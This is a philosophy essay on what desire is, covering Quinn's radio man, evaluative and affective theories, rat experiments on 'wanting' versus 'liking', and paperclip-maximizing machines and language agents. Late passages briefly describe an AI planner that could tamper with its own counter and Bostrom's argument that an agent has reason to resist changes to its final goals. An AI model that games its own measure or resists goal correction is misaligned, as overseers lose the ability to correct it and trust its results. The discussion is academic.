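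The problem bears even less on Scanlon's proposal, because his apparent reasons are reasons for acting. The computer enthusiast who has bought his computer may still think it a fine machine, but its features no longer seem to him to be reasons to buy it. On a related view, a desire is an appearance that something ought to be brought about. Pineda-Oliva grants that this view arguably avoids the problem, since it makes little sense for something to appear that way to a person who thinks it is already so.

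### Sentences that should sound contradictory

Nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining", even though both halves could be true. This is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. If wanting to smoke included believing that smoking is good, it should sound just as absurd to say "Smoking is not at all good, but I desire to smoke", because the speaker would in effect be denying that smoking is good while reporting her own belief that it is. But Baker observes that although she may sound irrational, we have no difficulty understanding her.

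This is strong evidence against the belief view but no evidence against the appearance view, because it is not absurd to say that two lines are equal but look unequal. Baker therefore offers a second sentence, "I desire to smoke, even though smoking does not seem good to me". If desiring something is a way for it to seem good, this should be a plain contradiction, but it does not sound like one, whereas "I see smoking as good, but it doesn't seem good to me" sounds awful. Oddie had claimed some linguistic support for his own side, since he found it slightly odd to call something good and add that one does not desire it. Baker hears nothing odd in "Exercise is good, but I don't desire to exercise".

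The second sentence is less damaging than the first. When someone says that smoking does not seem good to her, we readily take her to mean that it does not seem good on the whole, which is compatible with its seeming good in one way. Baker reports a referee's suggestion that the sentence sounds odder if we add "in any way at all". He agrees that it may, but still hears no contradiction. A defender of the appearance view could also point out that competent speakers do not always notice what their words imply, but she would have to explain why they notice the implication so easily when the speaker says "see as good" instead of "desire".

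The example also supports Baker's broader argument that the Humean can explain what desires do while assuming less than her opponents, because she posits no necessary link between being moved and seeing good. He admits that her opponents have one advantage. They can simply say that a person with a worthless aim has made a mistake, whereas the Humean must either give a longer account of what is wrong with the aim or accept that nothing is. Baker regards this as inconclusive, so he does not claim to have refuted the evaluative theory.

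### Favouring something without representing it as good

Some evaluative theorists think these objections arise from putting goodness in the wrong part of a desire. Anna's desire might be about the beer being good, as her belief that beer is good would be. Or it might be only about drinking the beer, and be favourable because of the way she thinks of it. Friedrich compares the statement that Sam smokes habitually with an order to Sam to smoke habitually. Both concern the same man and habit, but they differ in force. States of mind can differ this way too. A person who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* takes it as a fact, while someone who merely entertains the idea does not. The believer doesn't need a further thought that the idea is true.

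Tenenbaum proposes that desire is related to goodness as belief is to truth. On this kind of view, the radio man would have a desire if he favoured the radio's being on, even if he never thought of it as good. A cat could favour something in this way without having the concept of goodness. Friedrich's version also allows someone to want flowers on her grave without being under an illusion, because her desire isn't meant to represent a fact.

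Baker finds the relation obscure, since belief and truth are the only uncontroversial example of it. He considers Karl Schafer's suggestion that desires are like commands, and that a command presents an action as one that ought to be done, just as an assertion presents something as true. It would be strange to say "Close the door!" and then deny that the other person should close it. But Baker thinks this is strange because the speaker is trying to get the door closed, and her denial makes that less likely. He adds that supposing something, or asking about it, does not obviously present it as having any special property, so there is no general rule that commands and desires must follow.

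Favouring something also has to differ from being disposed to pursue it, and Pineda-Oliva argues that it is hard to say how. Philosophers usually distinguish believing something from hoping for it by the different causes and effects of the two states. If favouring is also defined by its causes and effects, these will have to include moving the person to get the thing, and the evaluative theory then becomes the motivational theory. On the thick reading, the radio man would already favour having the radios on.

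An evaluative theorist could answer that a desire has a further typical cause, the person's seeing something good in the object. Pineda-Oliva replies that a perception of good would then cause a desire, which in turn would cause a motive, when the perception could cause the motive directly. He does not mention that this answer also takes for granted what the favouring way was supposed to explain, namely what seeing something as good amounts to.

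The remaining option is that favouring consists in something other than causes and effects. Friedrich takes this option and identifies favouring a thing with feeling that one needs it. If Friedrich is right, the radio man lacks a desire because he does not feel that he needs radios on, rather than because he fails to represent them as good.

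## Does wanting something require feeling drawn to it?

Friedrich thinks the radio man lacks a feeling of need, but people often want things without feeling that they need them. Anna, for example, may just fancy a beer. Smithies and Weiss defend a broader view, the affective theory, on which a basic desire is a feeling of attraction or aversion, or a disposition to have one. The radio man feels nothing about radios and would still feel nothing if he thought about them. If the affective theory is right, he does not want the radios to be on, however clever he is at reaching them.

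### Attraction and compulsion

A hungry person feels drawn to eating, and someone who has eaten too much feels put off by it. A shoulder massage can feel pleasant for ten minutes and unpleasant after an hour. Fear of a barking dog differs from anger at it, but both are negative feelings about the dog. Smithies and Weiss say that all these experiences are conscious, are about something (a low mood may be about things in general), and have a positive or negative charge, called valence.

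On their view, the charge is part of what the experience is like. Feeling drawn to a beer differs from feeling put off by it in how it feels, not only in what it leads Anna to do. They leave open whether such a feeling represents the beer as good or just represents drinking it favourably, though they lean towards the second. So their theory is compatible with the idea that desires are appearances of goodness, provided that the person feels the appearance or is disposed to feel it.

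A person can also feel pushed towards something without feeling drawn to it. Scanlon's radio man, unlike Quinn's, feels such an urge. One might argue that an attraction is no better than an urge unless the person also thinks there is something good in the action. Smithies and Weiss reply that compulsion, such as the urge to vomit, feels different from attraction, so we can tell them apart without bringing in a thought about value. Someone with nausea may look forward to the relief, though, so a cleaner example is a patient trying not to blink during an eye examination, at least before her eyes begin to sting. She feels the blink coming, but nothing about it appeals to her.

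### The argument for the affective theory

Some desires, such as the paranoid man's desire to avoid his neighbour, give reasons only if something else supports them. Smithies and Weiss think that basic desires need no such support, and they compare them to perceptions. If Anna sees a cup on the table, she has a reason to believe that there is one, but she didn't need a reason to see it. Her perception is neither rational nor irrational, and they say the same of her liking for the taste of beer. Two basic desires can conflict, as two perceptions can, but this makes neither of them irrational, and Anna has to resolve the conflict by reasoning.

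Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every basic desire gives the person who has it a reason to act, and needs no support from other reasons in order to do so.
2. Only charged experiences, and dispositions to have them, can give reasons to act in this way.
3. So every basic desire is a charged experience or a disposition to have one.

Smithies and Weiss support the second premise by eliminating the alternatives. The radio man is supposed to show that a mere disposition to act gives no reason. An experience without a charge gives no reason either. Suppose a woman sees that a stranger is suffering and feels nothing about it. She may have a reason to help, but it comes from her grounds for believing that suffering is bad, not from what she sees. Beliefs about value do favour one outcome over another, but Smithies and Weiss think such beliefs give reasons only when the person has good grounds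 for them. If the radio man came to believe, irrationally, that radios ought to be on, he would still have no reason to turn them on. Here they require more than Quinn, who required only the thought that something good would result.

Feelings are the only candidate left. They also pass the test of reflection that the radio man's disposition was supposed to fail, since a person who feels drawn to something can usually tell that she does. Smithies and Weiss call the conclusion provisional because they may have overlooked a candidate.

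Anyone who thinks that some desires give no reasons will reject the first premise, and anyone who disagrees with Quinn's verdict about reasons will reject the second. Even if both premises are true, they imply only half of the theory, that every basic desire is affective. They don't imply that every charged experience, or disposition to have one, is a desire. To show that, Smithies and Weiss would have to add that any state that gives reasons without needing support is a desire.

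It is also unclear why an attraction should give a reason. Smithies and Weiss say that if Anna feels positively about doing something, she has a reason to believe it has some value, and that this is enough to give her a reason to do it. But then the feeling seems to matter as evidence of value, which Quinn could accept. They also say that people can feel attracted to things they know to be worthless. If Anna knows that something has no value, her feeling is no longer evidence that it has any, so it is hard to see how her reason could still come from evidence. They could reply that the positive charge counts in favour of acting by itself. They find it "extremely plausible" that some feelings give reasons, and many readers will agree, but with this reply they would be relying on intuition as much as Quinn did.

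### When feelings and motives come apart

A defender of the motivational theory might concede that wanting involves feeling but insist that it also involves being moved to act. Quinn himself thought that in some cases we would speak of desire only if a person's good opinion of something came with an appetite that "prods the will". If that is true of every desire, an attraction that doesn't move a person to act is not a desire.

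Smithies and Weiss reply with an example from David Lewis, a madman who feels pain just as we do but isn't at all moved to prevent it. They then imagine that his feelings move him in the wrong direction, so that he pursues pain even though the prospect fills him with dread, and avoids the pleasures that attract him. They think he wants what he feels drawn to, not what he pursues, because his feelings still give him reasons. He has every reason to avoid something that feels awful to him, though unfortunately he does the opposite.

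We could agree that he has this reason and still doubt that he wants to avoid the pain, since the argument also assumes that whatever gives such a reason is a desire. We also can't easily be sure the case is possible. If a man looks for pain every day and never winces, hesitates or complains, we may wonder what makes his feeling one of dread. Lewis tied pain more closely to motivation. He held that the madman's state counts as pain because that state plays pain's usual role in people generally. On that view there can be an occasional madman, but not a whole population that has always been like him.

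Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are easier to accept than the madman, whose feelings we have to weigh against everything he does. They have thoughts and feelings about the weather but no disposition to behave in any way. If they hope for sun and are miserable when it rains, it seems natural to say that they want sun, and they do nothing that suggests otherwise.

Neither example settles whether the radio man has a desire, because the madman and the Weather Watchers have feelings that do not motivate them in the normal way, while the radio man has a motive without the feeling. Someone could hold that either the feeling or the motive is enough for a desire, and that people normally have both.

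### Liking the result

Michael Smith thinks the radio man seems odd because he would not like having the radios on once he had turned them on. In *Scanlon on Desire and the Explanation of Action*, Smith (2011) says the man lacks an "affective orientation" towards the outcome, but does not conclude that he has no desire. Smith is attracted to what philosophers call the standard story of action, on which a desire is a disposition to behave, and the radio man has such a disposition. Smith and the affective theorists therefore disagree about whether the man wants the radios on.

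Smithies and Weiss distinguish liking a result from feeling attracted to it beforehand. A person may long for retirement and then find it boring, or dread a cocktail party and then enjoy it. Attraction can also be very painful, as in cravings and unrequited love. They think attraction, rather than liking, gives people reasons to act, because people can tell by reflection what attracts them but not always what they will enjoy.

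Suppose the radio man feels no attraction to turning on his first radio, but to his surprise he is delighted when the sound comes on. He then has what Smith said was missing. But when he reached for the knob, he had no more idea why than Quinn's man has. We might say he had an objective reason he did not know about, since he was going to enjoy the result, but no subjective one. After two or three radios he would expect the pleasure and probably begin to feel drawn to turning radios on, which may be why the two proposals are easy to confuse.

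### Two senses of wanting

Justin Gosling described sitting in his room after a morning's work, longing for a walk, when a note came from a depressed acquaintance who relied on his company. He went to visit the man with a sinking heart, and said he did not want to go at all. One could object that he was free to do as he pleased, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, thinks both claims are true because "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, while in the other sense she wants only what she finds appealing.

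Strength also means something different in each sense. A behavioural desire is stronger than another if the person would choose to satisfy it first, so Gosling's desire to make the visit was stronger. The strength of an attraction depends on how much the thing appeals to the person, and by that measure the desire for the walk was much stronger. Heathwood allows that there may be only one state with two dimensions, influence on the will and degree of attraction. The radio man's state would then have some influence on his will but no attraction.

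Heathwood draws the distinction to improve a theory of well-being on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so that your friend can have it. For the rest of the evening you are glad you were unselfish, but you still crave the pizza. You got the outcome you chose, yet you seem to have acted against your own interest. Heathwood can explain this if only attractions count towards well-being, because giving the slice away satisfied a behavioural desire and frustrated a real attraction. Similarly, a smoker who resists cigarettes for a month gets what he chooses at every moment but is miserable all month.

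Heathwood compares the radio man with an addict imagined by Derek Parfit. Each morning this addict wakes with a strong desire for a drug that gives him neither pleasure nor pain, and he always has a supply at hand. Giving him the addiction would produce many satisfied desires without doing him any good. Heathwood thinks that the radio man doesn't benefit from turning on radios either. This fits Quinn's verdict that the man has no reason to turn them on, since any benefit would give him a reason. But the lack of a benefit doesn't show that he has no reason, because people have reasons to do many things that don't benefit them.

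If "want" has two senses, the answer to Quinn's unanswered question depends on which one we mean. The radio man wants the radios on in the behavioural sense, at least on the thick reading, but not in the other sense. This would also weaken Smithies and Weiss's appeal to the ordinary idea of desire, since ordinary speakers would be using two ideas. But it does not help the subjectivist whom Quinn attacked, who used pro-attitudes to explain reasons, because we would still have to ask which kind of pro-attitude can explain them.

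### Desires no one is feeling, and duties no one enjoys

Anna still wants to pass her exam when she is asleep, so a desire can't simply be a feeling. Smithies and Weiss accept this, and give the example of someone who hates tomatoes and passes over them at a salad bar while absorbed in conversation. He feels no revulsion then, but he would if he thought about eating one. Smith's proposal is also about what a person would feel, since it can be true that someone would like a result even when she isn't liking anything at the moment. Heathwood's description of attraction needs a similar allowance for people who are asleep or distracted.

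Unconscious desires are harder for the affective theory to explain. The vain man who buys his newspaper at the stand with the mirror may feel nothing when he thinks about looking at himself. Smithies and Weiss could say that he feels drawn to the stand and is wrong about what attracts him. If he felt no pull toward the stand either, they would have to deny that he wants to see his reflection, although his route suggests that he does. Smith's account can handle this case more easily, because the man's disposition is enough for a desire, and whether he likes what he sees is a separate question.

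Gosling's visit poses a different problem, since he acted sensibly without feeling drawn to the visit. So the radio man's lack of feeling cannot by itself explain why he has no reason to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss can allow for this because they think well-founded beliefs about value also give reasons. Gosling had grounds for thinking that he ought to go, whereas the radio man has neither such a belief nor the feeling. Gosling's desire to make the visit was also not basic, and a non-basic desire needs no attraction of its own. A person may want cod liver oil for her painful joints, for example, and find it revolting. Smith could add that Gosling would have liked his acquaintance to cheer up, even though he did not like the visit.

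Smithies and Weiss's own example of duty is less clear. They describe a firefighter who feels obligated to rescue a child from a burning building, although he knows he may die. They use him to show that a person can feel positively about something without expecting to enjoy it. But a sense of obligation can feel more like a demand than an attraction, and he may be moved mainly by horror at the thought of the child's death. The theory can cover him either way, since aversion also counts as a charged feeling, but he may not be an example of positive feeling.

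Smithies and Weiss use the term "affective zombie" for a being that plans and pursues goals but never feels anything. The radio man is a partial affective zombie, because he pursues goals without feeling only when it comes to radios. Smithies and Weiss admit that an affective zombie's states could play the same role in producing action that our feelings play. On their theory it still has no basic desires, though they allow that it could have reasons based on well-founded beliefs about value. On Smith's view it has desires but would not like to see them fulfilled.

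Heathwood asks us to imagine a being of this kind that plays chess. He warns against picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who seems detached but cares about things and even cries. The chess player tries to win but would not mind losing. Heathwood concludes that winning does it no good, except perhaps in the loose sense in which oil is good for a car. He seems right that it is hard to feel glad for it. But he also says that it wants to win in the behavioural sense, so the example supports his view of well-being, not the claim that a being without feelings has no desires. Timothy Schroeder holds that a creature could have desires even if it could neither move nor feel. Heathwood replies that, if so, he will happily call his own view a theory about attraction and leave the word "desire" to others.

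### Rats that sought what they had avoided

Psychologists have tried to separate pursuit from pleasure in the laboratory. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson argued that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes rewards attractive but does not make them pleasant. Rats normally stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sweet tastes but gape at disgusting ones, and rats that had lost their dopamine still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when given sugar. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge uses "liking", in quotation marks, for reactions of this sort, which may or may not involve a conscious feeling. "Wanting", also in quotation marks, is a process that makes a reward, or a cue for it, grab attention and seem attractive. He distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, which involves thinking about a goal.

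Mike Robinson (not the Terry Robinson of the 1998 paper) and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue could become attractive before the animal had enjoyed what the cue signalled. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever signalled that a tube would squirt sugar water into the rat's mouth, another signalled a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater, and a third signalled nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

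After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not rise, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. When their sodium levels returned to normal, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

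The rats could not have been drawn by a memory of enjoying the salt, because until then they had only found it disgusting. Robinson and Berridge therefore showed that attraction can come before any enjoyment, but they did not show "wanting" without "liking". Near the end of the lever's appearances, over 80% of the rats made the faces that go with pleasant tastes. When they finally tasted the salt later that day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment as on any day before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which discusses an earlier experiment with a similar design, acknowledges that a salt appetite increases "liking" as well as "wanting". *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* also reports that rats low in sodium vigorously licked a salty solution that they otherwise found aversive.

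Robinson and Berridge's rats were also less flexible than they may seem. They were drawn to a lever in front of them, but Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments rats in the same state often failed to perform actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it in that state. Quinn's man is in a rather similar position, since he responds to the sight of a silent radio, but he isn't drawn to it.

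### Rats that sought what hurt them

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) report a stronger case in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They gave rats a virus that made cells in part of the amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to laser light. The laser switched on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave painful shocks. Six control rats, whose cells did not respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. The 16 rats whose cells did respond kept going back, and many of them chewed the rod. They took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third.

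The researchers then put a barrier in front of the rod. All five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each in 15 minutes, while the control rats crossed once at most. In another test, rats could poke their noses into a hole to hear a sound. The stimulated rats did this more than three times as often for a sound they had heard near the rod as for one from their home cage. This behavior is closer to the thick reading than nibbling at a lever is, since the rats had to get past an obstacle and learn a new way of getting something. But it depended largely on the laser. When the researchers turned the laser off, the rats touched the rod again, got a shock, and soon lost most of their interest.

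Warlow and colleagues call this perhaps the "strongest proof of principle" so far that "wanting" can occur with no "liking" at all. The stimulated rats flinched at each shock just as the control rats did, and in a separate experiment the same stimulation made rats more afraid of a sound that warned of a foot shock. Both findings count against the rival explanation that the laser dulled the pain, though the researchers allow that some rats may have felt less pain in their mouths. Most rats would not work for the laser alone, and only 7 of 29 did so consistently. This counts against a second explanation, that the laser itself felt good, but does not exclude it, because the laser might have been pleasant only in combination with the rod.

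It is also unclear what the rats wanted. They showed no interest in an identical rod without electricity, which might suggest that they wanted the shocks. But they sometimes held back a paw as though to avoid one, and Warlow and colleagues think it more likely that the rats were fascinated by the rod than that they wanted to be hurt. A follow-up study, *Wanting what hurts*, found that stimulating only the cells in the region with a particular dopamine receptor was enough to produce the same attraction. This helps explain what caused the behaviour, but not what the rat experienced, if it experienced anything.

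Experiments on people have produced less consistent results. Researchers have often measured wanting by asking how pleasant people expect something to be, which confuses wanting with liking. A difference between the results of two questionnaires is also weak evidence for two processes unless researchers predicted when the results would differ.

### What the rats leave open

Together, the experiments give good evidence that pursuit and pleasure have separable causes. If so, a creature could in principle keep seeking something that gives it no pleasure, as the radio man does. But the rats sniffed and nibbled at the rod and could hardly leave it alone, as we would expect if they felt drawn to it, so they are not clear examples of a bare drive. If they did feel drawn to it, Smithies and Weiss would say that they wanted to approach the rod and had some reason to. Smith would say that they wanted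 to approach it but did not like the result.

Berridge thinks that "wanting" need not be conscious, so the rats may have felt nothing of the kind. He cites a study in which cocaine users worked for doses too small to produce any effect they could feel. In another, researchers showed thirsty people pictures of faces too briefly for them to notice. People shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown neutral ones, and people shown angry faces drank less, but their reported moods did not change. This is evidence that something unfelt can strengthen a motive. It is weaker evidence that a desire can exist without any feeling, since the participants were already thirsty and the drink could have seemed more or less appealing without their moods changing.

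We cannot ask rats what they feel. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that emotions are conscious feelings, that speech is the best evidence of them, and that science cannot determine whether animals have any. Berridge answers that we cannot be certain of other people's feelings either, so it is a double standard to demand certainty only for animals. His point is fair, but it does not show what the rats felt. If the affective theory is true, we would need to know that to say whether they wanted the rod, whereas a motivational theorist can go by what they did. The experiments therefore cannot settle which theory of desire is right. Berridge leaves that question open by putting "wanting" in quotation marks, which names the process without claiming that it is what we ordinarily mean by the word.

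The rat's behaviour with the rod does not show that attraction is different from pleasure. Heathwood thinks that to take pleasure in something is to be attracted to it while believing that it is happening. On this view, a rat that was attracted to touching the rod should have enjoyed touching it, and the flinching suggests that it did not. But Heathwood could say that the rat was attracted to the rod from a few centimetres away, and that the shock ended the attraction only until the pain passed. People who long for retirement and then find it boring may go through something similar, though more slowly. To refute him, an experimenter would have to show that an animal felt drawn to the shock while it hurt, with no pleasure at all, and neither the number of touches nor the flinching can show that.

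## Applying the tests to a machine that maximizes

A rat may feel something when it goes back to the electric rod, but a simple program that chooses plans for making paperclips almost certainly feels nothing. Such a program is a maximizer, a system that picks whichever available action it predicts will score highest on some measure. To picture the radio man, we have to leave out the feelings and opinions that normally accompany a person's actions, and we can easily include some by mistake. This is less of a risk with a program because we can list what it contains.

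Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, or to count grains of sand, or to calculate the digits of pi. A final goal is one that the system does not pursue as a means to something else. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

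The Humean view of motivation supports Bostrom's thesis. If beliefs alone never move anyone, a machine intelligent enough to discover what is worth doing would not change its goal because of that discovery. But Bostrom does not rely on this view. Even if beliefs about what is good can motivate, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. It might also be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, so his thesis does not imply that a paperclip maximizer wants paperclips.

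Bostrom also writes of intelligence rather than "rationality", and by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He accepts that Parfit may be right to call indifference to future Tuesdays irrational, but points out that a man who had it could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine could be very good at making paperclips whether or not it has any reason to make them.

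### Two ways of acquiring a drive

A designer can give a machine a drive by writing down the quantity it should maximize. The program then contains a formula for the expected number of paperclips and a rule for choosing the plan with the highest number, and anyone who reads the program can find both. Bostrom says that if designers succeed in building in a goal, we can predict that the machine will pursue that goal, and that greater intelligence will make it more resourceful in pursuing it.

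Training works differently. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a number, called a reward, and a procedure adjusts the system so that outputs leading to high rewards become more likely. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains a method called Q-learning, in which the system keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. After each action, the method corrects the estimate in the direction of an error:

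error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken, R is the reward that followed, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a machine has to pick up a piece of wire, which earns nothing, and then bend it into a clip, which earns 10 and ends the task. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction changes an estimate by half the error. The first time the machine bends a wire, the error is 10, so its estimate for bending rises to 5. The next time it picks up a wire, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for picking up rises to 2.25, although no reward has ever come directly after that step. A system can learn the early steps of a long task this way.

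None of this requires the machine to represent what earned the rewards. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a trained agent may not adopt the reward function as its own goal. Some methods keep no estimates and only strengthen the tendency to produce whatever came before a high reward. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan recalls an experiment in which B. F. Skinner fed caged pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they did. One pigeon took to walking round the cage and another to thrusting its head into a corner. Food had happened to arrive after these movements and strengthened them, though they had not caused it to arrive.

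### Two paperclip machines

Suppose a designer builds a planner that scores plans by the expected number of clips. Plan A has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 clips, and Plan B has a 50% chance of producing 2,400. Either plan produces none if it fails. A scores 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and B scores 0.5 × 2,400 = 1,200, so the planner picks B. Then a supplier becomes less reliable, and B's chance of success drops to 30%. B's score falls to 720, and the planner switches to A. It would have switched at any chance below 37.5%, where the two plans score the same. Its measure hasn't changed, just as Anna still wants beer when she turns from the fridge to the garage.

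Imagine a second machine, a wire-bender, that got its drive from training. It received a reward for every clip and always had wire on the bench in front of it. It now makes a clip whenever its camera shows wire, and it never takes a detour. As long as wire is on the bench, an onlooker might not be able to tell the two machines apart.

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare this kind of difference to the one between slow and fast thinking in people. Model-based systems use internal representations of the world to plan, while model-free systems react to their current situation without anticipating what will follow. But the wire-bender is cruder than many model-free systems. A Q-learner that often met obstacles during training could learn to get around them, just as it learned to pick up wire before bending it. Both designed and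 trained systems can plan, but a designed system need not, since a designer could write the wire-bender's rule in one line.

### Which machine is after clips?

If one of the planner's presses jams, it recalculates and uses another, so it passes the tests of sensitivity to belief and new means. It will wait for next week's delivery if waiting raises the expected number of clips, and it will look around for wire if looking scores higher than anything else it could do. Its result on the trading test is stranger, because it will give up 1,200 clips today for 1,500 tomorrow, but nobody could tempt it with a concert ticket, since its measure counts only clips.

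The wire-bender fails these tests. If someone puts a sheet of glass in front of the wire, the machine's arm pushes against the glass. It keeps bending wire even if someone fills the room with finished clips. It resembles the patient who put on three pairs of glasses, except that he could also do other things.

On Stalnaker's definition, the planner desires clips if its predictions count as beliefs, because it is disposed to do what would produce the most clips if those predictions were true. The wire-bender doesn't desire clips, because nothing it registers about how to make them changes what it does. So a motivational theorist can say that the wire-bender, like the radio man on the thin reading, has only a disposition.

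Even with the planner, we have to check what it pursues. Suppose it could set its own clip counter to a million. Tampering with the counter doesn't raise a plan's score if the planner scores plans by the number of clips it predicts. But if it scores them by the counter reading it predicts, tampering beats every plan for making clips, and the planner is pursuing a high reading. This is like asking whether the radio man wants the radio on or only wants to hear the click.

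Lederman and Mahowald discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that this view does not require consciousness and allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes. On this view, the planner seems to have a desire, since it is hard to explain its switch from B to A without mentioning what both plans are for. The rule "if there is wire, bend it" explains the wire-bender's behaviour better than the hypothesis that it wants clips, because only the rule predicts that it will push against the glass. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report that interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett use a similar comparison to avoid attributing desires to thermometers. They require that beliefs and desires explain a thing's behaviour better than treating it as a physical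 system or an artefact would. An engineer with the planner's code could also predict the switch, so the interpretationist must add that an explanation can be better because it is simpler.

Butlin looks at a system's history instead of its present flexibility. He starts from Fred Dretske's account of action, which requires that a system has learned to produce an output when in a certain internal state, partly because that state is correlated with some feature of its surroundings. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets and the wire-bender both meet this condition. AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets it too, but Butlin thinks AlexNet pursues no goal. During training it receives the correct label for each picture, and its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin therefore also requires instrumental behaviour, meaning that an agent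 must produce outputs because they help it do well over a series of exchanges with its environment, for example by giving it access to later rewards.

On Butlin's account, the wire-bender has a goal if it learned to pick up wire because doing so led to bending it and being rewarded, even though it cannot now get round a sheet of glass. Butlin holds that having a goal requires a history of learning or selection, so a planner whose designer wrote every line, and which has never learned anything, seems to have no goal. This is hard to accept about a machine that drops plan B as soon as the odds make plan A better. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it. The requirement usefully excludes thermostats, but we could exclude them by requiring flexibility instead.

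### Does a high score present an outcome as good?

The planner's scores do not by themselves present one plan as better than another, though giving plan B 1,200 and plan A 900 looks like a judgment that B is better. Suppose we change the sign of every score, so that B gets −1,200 and A gets −900, and tell the machine to pick the lowest. It still picks B. If B's chance of success drops to 30%, its score becomes −720 and the machine switches to A, as the original would. The two versions behave identically in every situation. If a high number by itself presented an outcome as good, the second version would always be choosing what it presented as worst.

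The scores do not separate good outcomes from bad ones either. If we subtract 10,000 from every score in the original version, B gets −8,800 and A gets −9,100, and the planner still picks B. A person who prefers one plan to another may think both are dreadful or both are splendid, but nothing in the planner corresponds to that difference.

A functionalist will reply that favouring an outcome consists only in how the number and the choosing rule together determine what the machine does. The number alone is not enough, since an accountant's spreadsheet could contain the same two figures and favour neither plan. When we change the sign and the rule together, their joint role stays the same, so both versions of the machine favour the same outcomes.

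This is a good answer to the sign-flip, but an evaluative theorist who accepts it faces Pineda-Oliva's objection that the evaluative theory then becomes the motivational one.

To avoid this, the evaluative theorist can require more than a role in choice, such as a tendency to reconsider the thing when given an argument against it. The planner has no such tendency. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. If a more advanced version of the planner could understand an argument against paperclips, it would assess the argument by its likely effect on the number of paperclips.

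### Goals written in English

Some newer systems store their goals as sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a large language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each resident starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and the language model uses this and the resident's memories to plan its day. One resident, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every other resident, asked which activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

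Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on several theories, this resident has a desire to hold the party. On Stalnaker's theory, it has this desire because it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about a successful party, given what it has recorded about the town. An interpretationist can add that little besides this desire connects all those conversations. A representationalist holds that desiring something means having an internal representation of it with the right causal powers. Here, the representation is an English sentence that helps cause the resident's actions.

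A language agent could also resemble the radio man less than the planner does. Nothing in the planner bears on whether clips are worth making. A resident of Smallville, however, might record that a party would cheer up a lonely neighbour, and this sentence might affect its plans. If evaluating something means having the right pattern of thoughts and reactions, the sentence could be part of a thought in favour of the party. But if we deleted the sentence and the resident went on inviting people exactly as before, it would be idle, like the thoughts of Copp and Sobel's obsessed man, which have no connection with what he does.

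A language model without such files is harder to assess, because nobody has written its goal down in one place. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether such models have internal representations and dispositions to act. Researchers can investigate both by experiment.

The word "desire" in a system's design is not evidence that the system has one. Engineers have long built what they call belief-desire-intention agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of this work, uses "desires" for the objectives or situations that an agent aims to accomplish, and describes systems that store them as strings of numbers inside a neural network. An engineer could label the planner's measure "desire" or "aversion" without changing the calculation or what the machine does.

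### Attraction without feeling

The planner resembles Heathwood's chess player, which tries to win but would not mind losing. Smithies and Weiss would say the planner has no basic desires. In a person, feeling drawn to something differs from dreading its absence, even when both feelings lead to the same choice. In a program, maximizing the number of clips differs only arithmetically from minimizing how far that number falls short of a target the program can never reach.

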